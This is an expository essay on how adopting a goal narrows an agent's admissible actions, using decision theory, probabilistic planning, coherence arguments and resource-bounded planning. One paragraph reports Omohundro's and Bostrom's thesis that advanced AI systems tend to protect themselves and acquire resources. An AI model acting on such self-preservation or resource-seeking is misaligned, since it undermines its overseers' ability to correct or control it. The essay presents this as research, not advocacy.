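# How pursuing a goal narrows the actions open to an agent

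## What it means for a goal to narrow an agent's options

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Without a goal, an agent can do anything it is able to do. Once it adopts a goal, fewer actions remain open to it, because some cannot lead to the goal, some require more resources than it has or depend on facts it does not know, and some fail too often. Decision theory, the study of automated planning in computer science, and the philosophy of practical reason (reasoning about what to do) all study the actions that remain, mostly under different names.

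Jon Elster's *Desires and Opportunities* (1989) treats an action as the result of two filters. Physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints first reduce the abstractly possible actions to an "opportunity set", which is the same whatever the person wants. Some mechanism, usually rational choice, then picks one action from that set. Edward Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959) describes a planner's "opportunity area", the courses of action really open to someone with a given stock of money, authority, information, time and skill. Here the goal does narrow the options, because the planner counts only courses that would attain the ends sought, and the area may be very small or empty. A precise version of Banfield's idea needs a budget, a description of what the agent knows, and a figure for how much risk it accepts.

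### Strategies, outcomes and goals

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon distinguished three things that people conflate in everyday talk: the alternatives an agent can choose, the outcomes that may follow, and the value the agent places on each outcome. An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the analysis uses. One analysis might use the outcome "arrives at 17:40 with €20 left", while a coarser one might use "arrives in time".

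A useful unit for describing an agent's alternatives is the strategy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation it can tell apart from the others. "Take the train" is a strategy with no branches. "Ask which road is open, then drive that road" has one branch for each answer. "Drive the open road" is not a strategy for someone who cannot tell which road is open.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Simon's simplest case uses only two numbers, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. This is a threshold goal, which the agent either meets or does not. A threshold goal may bundle several conditions, each of them a constraint on the outcome. Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, though any sensible seller prefers the second. Simon defends the two-valued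 form by arguing that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and that two values can approximate a finer scale when further gains matter less and less. This defense works for many cases but not all. The two-valued form does fit a goal with a deadline well.

### A traveller with ten options

At noon, a traveller has €100 and needs to reach a city 300 km away by 18:00, with at most a 10% chance of failure. There are two roads, one over the mountains and one along the coast. One is closed, but the traveller doesn't know which, and each is equally likely. The open road gives a 96% chance of arriving in time, so picking a road at random gives half that, 48%. Asking first which road is open adds €5 to the cost of the drive and takes a little time, so the chance of arriving in time is then 95% rather than 96%.

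| Option | Cost | Chance of arriving by 18:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | €0 | 0 | Cannot reach the goal |
| Walk | €0 | 0 | Cannot reach the goal |
| Taxi | €450 | 0.98 | Over budget |
| Flight | €180 | 0.95 | Over budget |
| Train | €80 | 0.92 | Admissible |
| Bus | €30 | 0.80 | Too risky |
| Hitch-hike | €0 | 0.40 | Too risky |
| Mountain road | €50 | 0.48 | Too risky |
| Coast road | €50 | 0.48 | Too risky |
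| Ask, then drive | €55 | 0.95 | Admissible |

The budget removes the taxi and the flight, which leaves eight options. Staying and walking have no chance of success, so removing them leaves six. The risk limit, which is the largest chance of failure the agent accepts, then removes the bus, hitch-hiking and the two blind drives, leaving two options.

The options counted in the table do not include "drive the open road", because the traveller cannot do this without finding something out first. It would cost €50 and succeed with probability 0.96, better than any other option within the budget.

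### The admissible set

Let S(I) be the set of strategies open to an agent with information I, let b be its budget and δ its risk limit, and let G be the set of outcomes in which it meets its goal. The admissible set is

A(b, I, δ, G) = { s in S(I) : cost(s) ≤ b and P(G given s) ≥ 1 − δ }.

A strategy is admissible if the agent knows enough to follow it, can pay for it, and would reach the goal by following it with probability at least 1 − δ. A strategy is feasible if it meets the cost condition, whether or not it serves the goal. For the traveller, b is €100, δ is 0.10, and A contains taking the train and asking first.

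Planning researchers arrived at nearly the same idea. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) defines tasks with a starting state, actions with uncertain results, a goal and a budget from which each action deducts its cost. One of its problems, AtLeastProb, is to find a strategy that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability θ, or to prove that none exists. With θ = 1 − δ, the correct answers are the strategies in the admissible set, except where a strategy sometimes overspends. The paper counts the overspending runs as failures but can still accept the strategy, whereas the definition above excludes any strategy whose cost could exceed b. When prices are fixed, as they are for the traveller, the two rules agree for any risk limit below 100%.

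Goldman and Boddy (2013), in *Epsilon-Safe Planning*, use the same threshold, a chance of success of at least 1 − ε. They take it from the engineering of risky systems, where people set a bound on failure because they cannot or do not want to write down a full utility function. Their example shows why P has to be the probability for the strategy as a whole. A skier can drive to either of two resorts and can look at each road before taking it. The chance of a blizzard is 0.1, and the chance that a given road is clear is 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so both roads are shut about 8.1% of the time. A planner that treated the roads as independent would calculate 0.8%, and with a risk limit of 5% it would wrongly accept a plan to try one road and then the other.

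Information enters the definition through S(I), and it can determine whether the admissible set is empty. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013) describes a robot that must paint a part, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and report that it has finished. The part has a 0.3 chance of being flawed. Without inspecting, the robot does best to assume that the part is sound, and it succeeds with probability at most 0.7. If it inspects first and uses the result to choose between shipping and rejecting, the probability rises to 0.92, even though the sensor misses one blemish in ten and the painting fails one time in twenty. With the threshold at 0.8, every admissible plan therefore includes an inspection, which must come before the painting because paint covers the blemish that reveals a flaw.

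An agent will follow only one strategy, but computing the whole set gives it alternatives if an action unexpectedly becomes unavailable. For this reason, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, compute a multi-strategy, which lists several allowed actions in each state and guarantees the required property whichever of them the controller takes. In one example, a robot has to reach a target in at most 5 moves on average while another robot may block its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes exactly 5, so the multi-strategy allows both first steps. Similarly, if the trains stop running, the traveller can still ask and drive. However, a list of allowed actions can leave out some admissible strategies, because two strategies that each meet the requirement may fail if the agent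 starts on one and switches to the other halfway.

### How the set changes with each limit

Changing one limit while everything else stays fixed moves the admissible set in a predictable direction.

- **More resources never shrink it.** A strategy that costs at most €100 also costs at most €200. With €180 the traveller gains the flight, and with €450 the taxi as well. An increase from €100 to €150 adds nothing, but it takes nothing away either.
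- **Finer information never shrinks it.** An agent that can tell more situations apart can still act alike in all of them, so it keeps every strategy it had. If a free road report reached the traveller at noon, "drive the open road" would join the train and asking first.
- **A larger risk limit never shrinks it.** Raising δ lowers the bar 1 − δ. At 20% the bus comes in, with a chance of exactly 0.80. At 5% only asking first survives, and at 4% nothing the traveller can afford is good enough.
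- **A stricter goal never enlarges it.** If every outcome that meets the new goal also met the old one, no strategy can be more likely to reach the new goal than the old. Moving the deadline to 17:00 can push the train below 0.90, but it cannot lift the bus above it.

The word "never" applies only if everything else stays fixed. If carrying more cash attracts thieves, the chances of success change along with the budget, and the comparison no longer applies.

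### Why a maximiser is different

With a threshold goal, the pay-off is 1 if the goal G is met and 0 if it is not. The expected value of a strategy s is therefore 1 × P(G given s) + 0 × (1 − P(G given s)), which is its chance of success. A maximiser with such a goal keeps only the feasible strategies whose chance of success is highest. Steinmetz and colleagues call the problem of finding these strategies MaxProb.

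For a maximising traveller with €100, the only candidate is asking first, at 0.95. With €180, the flight ties with it, so there are two candidates. With €450, the taxi's 0.98 beats both, and the taxi becomes the only candidate. The extra money has ruled out asking first and the flight, although both work as well as before. Information can have the same effect. The free road report makes 0.96 available, so asking first is no longer a candidate.

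A stricter goal can enlarge the maximiser's set. If the traveller had to arrive by 12:05, all eight affordable options would have a zero chance of success and tie for best, so the set would grow from one option to eight. The admissible set would be empty, which is the more useful result.

There may also be no best strategy to keep. Draper and colleagues point out that when an action sometimes fails at random, another attempt always raises the chance of success a little, so no finite plan is best. A threshold avoids this problem and saves work. In Simon's procedure for threshold goals, the agent picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes all lie within it, which amounts to a risk limit of zero. Simon tried such a search on two chess positions and estimated that it cut some 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than 100. Steinmetz and colleagues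 stop their search as soon as they have a strategy that is good enough or a proof that none exists, which let their programs solve 7 to 8% more of the test problems.

This doesn't make maximising a mistake, but the claim that "an agent with this goal will do X" is much stronger for a maximiser than for an agent content with any admissible option.

### Three senses of "may"

"The traveller may take the train" can mean at least three things, two of which linguists distinguish by what the possibility is relative to. Kai von Fintel's encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* separates circumstantial modality, which concerns what is possible given the circumstances, from teleological modality, which concerns the means to a particular goal. In the circumstantial sense, the traveller may walk, since nothing prevents it, but may not take the taxi, which costs too much. In the teleological sense,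 the traveller may take the taxi, which would very probably get them there, but may not walk, because walking would not.

Actions can serve a goal to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that philosophers often count something as a means even if it has only some chance of helping. By that standard, hitch-hiking is a means to arriving on time. The risk limit sets a cutoff, so that an action either counts as serving the goal or doesn't.

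What rationality permits depends on how the agent's intentions, beliefs and goals fit together. The train and asking first are both admissible, and the traveller can rationally refuse the train because asking first is also sufficient. It would be incoherent to keep the goal and the risk limit, see that only these two options satisfy both, and settle on neither. (The traveller might also drop the goal, but when that is reasonable is a separate matter.) Rationality also doesn't permit every admissible action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska and could either go by ship for free or fly for more than the job would pay. If the goal is simply to get to Alaska and the person can afford the flight, flying is admissible. Someone who also cares about the money presumably ought to take the ship.

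The admissible set depends on the agent's information, which can differ from the facts. Suppose the mountain road is the open one, but the traveller doesn't know this. A bystander who does know could truly tell the traveller "you may take the mountain road", since it gives a 0.96 chance of arriving by 18:00, while on the traveller's own information the chance is 0.48. What law or morality allows is a separate question, which linguists call deontic. A stolen car, for example, might reach the city by 18:00 even though taking it is illegal.

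### Final and instrumental goals

The traveller probably wants to be in the city by 18:00 for some further reason, such as seeing a sick friend. Seeing the friend is then the final goal, which the traveller wants for its own sake, and arriving by 18:00 is an instrumental goal, which the traveller wants only because it helps with something else. Instrumental goals create further limits. A traveller who spends more than €45 on lunch can no longer afford the €55 for asking and driving, let alone the train, and the best option left is the bus, with a 0.80 chance of arriving on time. "Spend no more than €45 before leaving" is an instrumental constraint. It applies only because breaking it makes the goal less likely, and it would no longer apply if someone offered a free lift.

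A traveller with a different goal would probably guard the money too. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) generalized this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

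## Stating the goal so that it rules something out

If the traveller's goal is to reach the city by 18:00, only two of the ten options remain. Knowing only that the traveller has some goal rules out none of them, because any behaviour perfectly serves some goal. An analyst therefore has to limit what may count as a goal and decide how to describe outcomes before working out what a goal excludes.

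### Any behaviour fits some goal

For any complete course of events, including everything the agent does in it, there is a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that course and 0 to every other. An agent that brings about that course gets the highest possible utility. The construction also works for a whole strategy in an uncertain world. Over a fixed number of steps, the agent gets one point each time its action matches what the strategy prescribes after the events so far. Each departure from the strategy loses a point, so following it throughout earns the highest score.

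Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction in 2018 to answer a popular argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, theorems show that a competent agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, and such agents are dangerous. Shah objected that a robot that twitches at random also fits this description, so fitting it cannot imply that an agent pursues anything in the ordinary sense. Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, thinks Shah missed something but agrees that every object maximises the function that gives 1 to its actual consequences and 0 to all others.

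Richard Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that whether an agent's choices can count as a mistake depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the agent has paid $150 to be back where it began, which looks like a mistake. If an outcome is the whole course of events, the agent may like making the round trip, and no series of choices could count as a mistake.

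### Counting paths on a grid

A small board shows how much this matters. A piece starts in the bottom-left square of a 3×3 board and makes exactly four moves, each one square up, down, left or right. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard's, each move takes the piece to a square of the other colour. After four moves it is back on its starting colour, which only the corners and the centre have. Of the 48 possible paths, ten end in the starting corner, eight in each of the two corners nearest to it, six in the opposite corner and sixteen in the centre.

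The goal "finish in the opposite corner" depends only on where a path ends, and 6 of the 48 paths meet it. A goal that depends on the whole route can rule out more. "Finish in the opposite corner without entering the centre" leaves 2 paths, and "follow exactly this path" leaves 1.

With five possible end points, there are 2⁵ = 32 threshold goals about the end point, including one that accepts all five and one that accepts none. Each of these goals treats all paths to the same end point alike, so if one path to the opposite corner is good enough, all six are. There are 2⁴⁸ threshold goals about the whole course, about 280 trillion, and for each path one of them accepts that path and no other. An observer can therefore always find a whole-course goal that fits the path the piece took. An observer can always find an end-point goal that fits too, since the piece finishes somewhere, but any such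 goal also accepts at least five paths that the piece did not take.

### Goals about later states

One reply to Shah is to consider only goals about later states of the world, not about the actions that lead to them. John Wentworth's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) proves that this restriction rules out some strategies. In Wentworth's setting, each action has only one possible result, the agent always knows the current state, and only the final state has value. Some strategies are then optimal only if all final states are equally good, so an agent that prefers some final states to others would not choose them.

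A number game from Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* can illustrate the proof. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. Only the final number is worth anything. On each turn the player may double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1.

Suppose one turn remains. A player holding 10 can reach 20 by doubling or 9 by subtracting 1. A player holding 18 can reach the same two numbers, 20 by adding 2 and 9 by halving. Consider a strategy that moves from 10 to 20 but from 18 to 9. The first move is optimal only if 20 is worth at least as much as 9, and the second only if 9 is worth at least as much as 20, so both are optimal only if the two numbers are worth the same. With more turns left, the same reasoning applies to the best final numbers the player can still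 reach from 20 and from 9. If such reversals link every final state to every other, the strategy is optimal only for a player who is indifferent between all of them.

The evidence has to be the player's whole strategy, including what they would do with numbers that never come up, because a player who finishes a single game on 9 may just like 9. Wentworth also points out that the theorem fails if the player can earn rewards along the way, since rewards for each step can make any strategy optimal. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure what state it is in. Within those limits, Wentworth seems right that the farther the thing an agent values is from a decision, the more we can learn about the decision from the goal.

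The restriction also excludes goals that people really have. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. No later state has to contain a record of whether that happened. Another example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely remembering the rest. A reply to *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes someone who wants to get out of debt and also to act with honour at every step, a goal that is partly about later states and partly about conduct.

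The analyst also has to choose which features of the later state matter, because saying that only later states count is not enough. Ngo notes that the traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories, so the state is not quite the same. If the piece on the board kept a record of its moves and that record counted as part of the final state, the five end points would become 48, and every path would again be uniquely best for some goal. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions behind this argument but still agreed with its general point.

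### Goals that are simple to describe

Another reply is to prefer simple goals. A utility function that singles out one exact course of events must generally describe that course, so nobody can write it down until the behaviour is over, and it predicts nothing new. But length alone does not distinguish such a goal from one that specifies only an outcome, since on the board "up, up, right, right" is as short as "finish in the opposite corner".

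The two goals differ when circumstances change. If someone blocks the top-left square, the fixed path becomes impossible, and the goal of following only that path doesn't specify what to do instead. The goal of reaching the opposite corner still leaves five paths. A useful goal therefore predicts behaviour in situations other than the one that suggested it. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also starts from the behaviour that a utility function predicts.

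This still leaves open whether real agents have simple goals. Shah concedes that an AI system that stores its utility function explicitly would probably have a fairly simple one, and would then probably behave in a goal-directed way. That is a claim about how people might build such systems, and it needs its own evidence.

### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments try to show that an agent without a consistent utility function harms itself. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose version Shah and Ngo answer, sets one out in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The standard illustration is an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and three pence less.

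The mathematics behind these arguments is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent's preferences between gambles fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
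- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that this theorem contains nothing about losing money. The link between breaking an axiom and losing money comes from separate "money-pump" arguments, which rest on assumptions an agent might not share. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who valued the two equally would prefer the egg once the dollar was added.

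An agent with such a gap might turn down the egg and the dollar in favour of the album, then swap the album for the egg alone and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. An agent with this policy keeps the album without having to act against its preferences. Johan Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, objects in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems* that the egg with the dollar is gone by the second choice, so the agent has no reason to let it affect the decision. Thornley replies that the dispute is about what advanced systems will do, which may differ from what rationality requires. Thornley seems right on that narrower question, since an agent that remembers its choices could easily follow the policy. But its choices would then depend on its past, so a goal about final possessions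 alone would not fully describe the agent.

The philosopher Adam Bales adds that a money pump is harmless unless someone is able to exploit it. Company boards that decide by majority vote can end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet many survive in highly competitive markets. Removing every inconsistency also has disadvantages. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a serious drawback of the classical picture is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which the agent would need to update its beliefs exactly and compare an exponentially large number of possible courses of events.

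Bales's most relevant objection here returns to Shah's point. The fruit trader may value a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. If so, it got what it wanted each time and lost nothing it cared about more. The trades are a loss only if we assume that an apple at three is the same outcome as an apple at noon and that the agent wants to keep its pence. We can therefore use coherence arguments to test an agent only after someone has specified how to describe the outcomes.

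Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Agents that notice they are wasting what they value have a reason to change, their makers have a reason to change them, and competition favours agents that waste less. These pressures make coherent behaviour more likely but not certain, and they are little guide to which goals the agents will have.

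### Choices in stating a goal

The same board can show what each part of a goal's wording does.

| Goal for the four moves | Paths left, of 48 |
|---|---|
| Finish in a corner or in the centre | 48 |
| Enter the centre at some point | 32 |
| Enter the centre by the second move | 24 |
| Finish in the centre | 16 |
| Never enter the centre | 16 |
| Finish in the opposite corner | 6 |
| Enter the centre and finish in the opposite corner | 4 |
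| Never enter the centre and finish in the opposite corner | 2 |
| Follow one exact path | 1 |
| Never enter the centre and finish there | 0 |
| Finish in the middle of a side | 0 |

**How finely to describe outcomes.** A workable rule is to treat two courses of events as the same outcome if the agent would not care which of them happened. A coarser description leaves out differences that affect the agent's choices, such as what a traveller spent in order to arrive in time. A finer one makes every choice unique. Ngo gives the example of a person who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later. Most people would call that inconsistent, though strictly the later outcome is different because it includes the memory of having refused. Where possible, the analyst should settle the description before seeing the behaviour, for instance by asking the agent what it cares about. The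 level of description also matters for claims about many goals at once, such as J. Dmitri Gallow's results on randomly chosen desires.

A goal rules out more paths when its deadline is earlier. "Enter the centre by the second move" leaves 24 paths, while allowing all four moves leaves 32. Being in the centre at the end is a different goal, with 16 paths, because a piece that enters early may leave again. A goal with no deadline may exclude almost nothing on any particular day. Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* describes Mary, who wants to run a marathon but has no exact date in mind. She will fail if she waits too long, but there are many races she could enter before then.

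A goal can be stated as a threshold to reach or a utility function to maximise. Suppose the opposite corner is worth 2 points, the centre 1 and everything else 0. A maximiser can take only the 6 paths to the opposite corner, while an agent with a threshold of 1 point can take any of 22. The university page *Goals* calls threshold goals "hard" and contrasts them with soft goals, which an agent can meet only to a degree.

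How much a condition excludes depends on the other conditions. "Never enter the centre" leaves 16 paths by itself, 2 if the path must also finish in the opposite corner, and none if it must finish in the centre.

### Simon on goals as constraints

Simon treated having several conditions at once as the normal case. In the 1953 draft of his 1955 paper on rational choice, he describes someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, with no common scale for the three. The person sets a minimum for each and counts a job as satisfactory if it meets all three. The same method works for a group, with one minimum for each member.

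Writing about organisations in 1964, Simon went further and argued that people rarely make decisions with a single goal in mind. They look for a course of action that satisfies a whole set of constraints, and the set is better described as the goal than any one constraint in it. We call the traveller's arrival the goal, and the budget and the risk limit constraints on it, but we could equally say that the traveller's goal is to spend no more than €100, provided there is a 90% chance of arriving by 18:00. The same two options would remain.

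The label starts to matter once the agent maximises. With €450 to spend, a traveller who maximises the chance of arriving takes the taxi, while one who minimises cost, subject to a 90% chance of arriving, pays €55 to ask and drive. To state a maximiser's goal, we therefore have to specify which quantity it maximises and which it only keeps within bounds.

### Satisficing and maximising

To satisfice, in Simon's term, is to accept an option because it is good enough. In Simon's model the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one, so predicting its choice requires knowing the order in which it examines them. Simon suggests that an agent's "aspiration level", the level it counts as satisfactory, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory may lower this level or consider options it had ignored.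 A prediction that assumes the level is fixed can therefore fail even if the level was right at the start.

Whether satisficing is rational is disputed. Tenenbaum finds it implausible that an agent can always justify choosing an option over a better one on the grounds that it is good enough. A house seller like the one in Simon's example may reasonably take a good offer instead of waiting for a better one. But if a buyer offers a choice between $150,000 and $160,000, with nothing else at stake, taking the lower sum is plainly irrational.

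A defender of maximising can explain both cases. The seller who does not wait also wants to avoid months of anxiety and wasted time, and so satisfices on price while maximising overall. If so, whether the seller counts as a satisficer depends partly on whether the description of outcomes includes the waiting. Tenenbaum answers that many goals, including Mary's marathon, are too vague and take too many separate actions for a best option to exist. This is a better reason for satisficing than the house sale, because adding anxiety or lost time to the description would not create a best option.

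### Signs of a badly stated goal

A goal can sound demanding and still exclude nothing. "Finish in a corner or in the centre" names only five of the nine squares, but all 48 paths meet it. A goal also excludes nothing when an analyst writes it to fit behaviour already seen, or when the agent cannot affect what it is about. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so it always does as well as it could, and under a careless definition it would count as pursuing cheese perfectly.

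A goal that excludes everything may contain a contradiction, such as never entering the centre and finishing there. Dropping the conditions one at a time shows which of them conflict. Here, dropping either one leaves 16 paths. A consistent goal can also exclude everything if the agent cannot reach it with the moves it has. The same goal can exclude everything in one situation and nothing in another. "Finish in the middle of a side" is impossible in four moves, but if the piece makes five, all 128 paths end in the middle of a side.

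## Removing actions the agent's resources cannot support

Each option in the traveller's table had a single price, so the traveller could tell whether it was affordable by comparing that price with the budget. Most plans have several steps, and an agent that checks only the price of the next step may pay for all the early ones and then be unable to afford the last.

Suppose a rover has to photograph a rock and then reach its charger. Driving from the start to the rock uses 3 units of charge, and driving from the rock to the charger uses 2. The rover can also go to a viewpoint first, which uses 1 unit, and then on to the rock, which uses 3. If it starts with 5 units and goes to the viewpoint first, it arrives at the rock with 1 unit left, which is not enough to reach the charger.

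### Working backward from the goal

Let N(s) be the smallest charge that can get the rover from situation s to its goal. At the goal, N is 0. In any other situation,

N(s) = the minimum, over the actions a available in s, of c(s, a) + N(s′),

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and s′ is the situation it leads to. An action is open to a rover with charge e only if c(s, a) + N(s′) ≤ e.

At the charger, with the photograph taken, N is 0. At the rock it is 2, and at the viewpoint it is 3 + 2 = 5. From the start, driving to the rock requires 3 + 2 = 5 units and going to the viewpoint requires 1 + 5 = 6, so N(start) is 5. With 4 units neither action is open to the rover, with 5 it must drive straight to the rock, and with 6 it can take either action.

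The description of a situation has to include everything that affects what the agent still has to do. "At the charger" is too coarse because it omits whether the rover has the photograph, and a rover that arrives without it has not finished.

The traveller's €45 limit on lunch comes from the same calculation, with €55 as the amount still needed.

For the rover, adding up the energy used on each complete route would give the same answer. But the number of routes can double at every fork, while the backward method needs only one figure for each situation. Total energy use is also an unreliable test when the agent can recharge on the way. A trip of 12 units is possible with a 10-unit battery if there is a charger 4 units along the route, but not if the only charger is 1 unit along.

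### Uncertain costs and recharging

*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain results. It replaces N(s′) with the largest N among the situations the action might lead to, so the agent always has enough charge for the worst case. The calculation starts with N at 0 for the goal and infinity everywhere else, then updates every value until none changes. If N is still infinite for a situation at the end, no amount of charge guarantees that the agent will reach the goal from there.

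Suppose the drive from the rock to the charger uses 2 units on firm ground but 4 if the rover meets sand, which happens one time in ten. N(rock) rises to 4 and N(start) to 7, so a rover with 6 units has no open action. If it planned using the average of 2.2 units, it would set off and run out of charge one time in ten. With a 10% risk limit, the rule Steinmetz and colleagues use would allow the rover to set off, but the admissible set excludes that action.

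When the agent can recharge, the best action may depend on how much charge it has. In an example from Blahoudek and colleagues, an agent can try an action that uses 5 units and has an even chance of failing. After a failure, it needs 5 more units to get back to a recharging point. So it should try the action only when it has at least 10 units, and otherwise go back and recharge first. By repeating this, it reaches its target with probability 1 and never runs out of charge.

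The size of the battery is a separate limit from the starting charge. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) gives a method for finding the smallest battery that is enough. In an example with the same 10-unit rule, the agent needs an 11-unit battery because it uses 1 unit on the way from the recharging point. With a 10-unit battery, it could never safely make the attempt, however often it recharged.

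An agent that has to keep going also needs to know which chargers it can rely on. Suppose its battery holds 8 units and charger C lies at the bottom of a steep valley, where driving to any other charger uses at least 9 units. An agent that recharges at C cannot reach another charger, so it should not count on C. If the only road from charger B leads down to C, the agent should not count on B either, even though the drive down uses only 6 units. Blahoudek and colleagues repeat this check until it rules out no more chargers.

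### Viability theory

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, covers any limits on the state of a system, including those set by a resource that runs down. *The method of characteristics revisited* defines the viability kernel as the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits, ideally forever. It defines the viable-capture basin of a target as the set of states from which the system can reach the target before it breaks a limit.

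For the rover, this basin consists of every combination of place and charge in which the charge is at least N. The start with 5 units is in the basin, but the viewpoint with 4 is not, so a rover there can no longer succeed even though it still has charge. With a deadline, the basin also depends on the time. In *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* (2025), a producer has to be at the target at a fixed time T, so a position that is good enough early on may later leave too little time to get there.

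An analyst can find the kernel by starting with every acceptable state and removing those from which failure is certain. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) uses the set of states from which the system can stay within its limits up to time k. This set can only shrink as k grows, and once it stops shrinking, it is the kernel. An analyst who stops too soon may keep states from which failure is certain but more than k steps away. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the same method to actions. It starts with the actions that do not cause immediate failure, removes those that lead to a state with no remaining action, and repeats the removal until nothing changes.

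*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake and the farms beside it. The lake must not become eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients), and the farmers must be able to stay in business. In some states the system meets both limits today, but no existing action, not even the most severe control, can keep it from breaking one of them later. The remaining remedies are to relax the limits, allow more effective controls, or change how the system works.

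### Several resources and several plans

With two resources, N becomes a set of pairs rather than a single number. Suppose the rover at the rock can reach the charger by a steep route that uses 4 units of charge and 1 hour, or by a flat route that uses 2 units and 3 hours. If it has 3 units and 2 hours left, it passes a separate test for each resource, because it has enough charge for the flat route and enough time for the steep one. But it doesn't have enough of both for either route. The analyst therefore has to check whether the rover has enough charge and time for at least one of the pairs, (4, 1) or (2, 3).

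*The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) describes a game in which a player has to keep two stocks from falling below zero against an opponent. The smallest sufficient starting stocks include both (2, 1) and (3, 0), while (2, 0) is not enough.

When several plans draw on the same resource, the agent must also check that there is enough for all of them. A traveller with €100 can afford the €80 train or a €30 present, but not both. Comparing each with the full €100 counts €10 twice. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and count a shared cost twice. If the traveller has two errands in the city and one €55 drive serves both, the total is €55, not €110.

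Whether two plans conflict can depend on how much of each the agent has settled. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to spend all their cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan to buy the book that leaves the method of payment open, since the person could use a credit card. An analyst who assumes too early that the person will pay for the book with cash will therefore rule out a lunch that the person could have had.

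Logicians have built resource limits into formal languages for describing what agents can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic, which computer scientists use to check multi-agent systems, has formulas stating that a group can ensure some result whatever everyone else does. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) adds a budget to these formulas. For the rover, "can photograph the rock and reach the charger with 5 units" is true, but the same formula with 4 units is false. Such logics are useful when several agents pool resources or work against each other, but small differences in how they define truth can determine whether any program could settle every case. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) simplifies the checking by assuming that one resource, such as time, always runs down, which keeps every plan finite.

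### How hard the calculation is

Blahoudek and colleagues prove that the backward method takes polynomial time when there is one resource and the agent can restore it only at recharging points, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

For a long time, the problem looked harder when actions could add charge as well as use it and an opponent made some of the moves. Computer scientists call this an energy game. It is equivalent to a deterministic mean-payoff game, in which two players move along a graph with a number on each edge, one trying to raise the long-run average and the other to lower it. Roughly, an agent that starts with enough charge can keep going forever if it can keep its average gain at or above zero. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) noted that nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm despite much research, and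 in 2021 Blahoudek and colleagues still thought that finding one would take a theoretical breakthrough.

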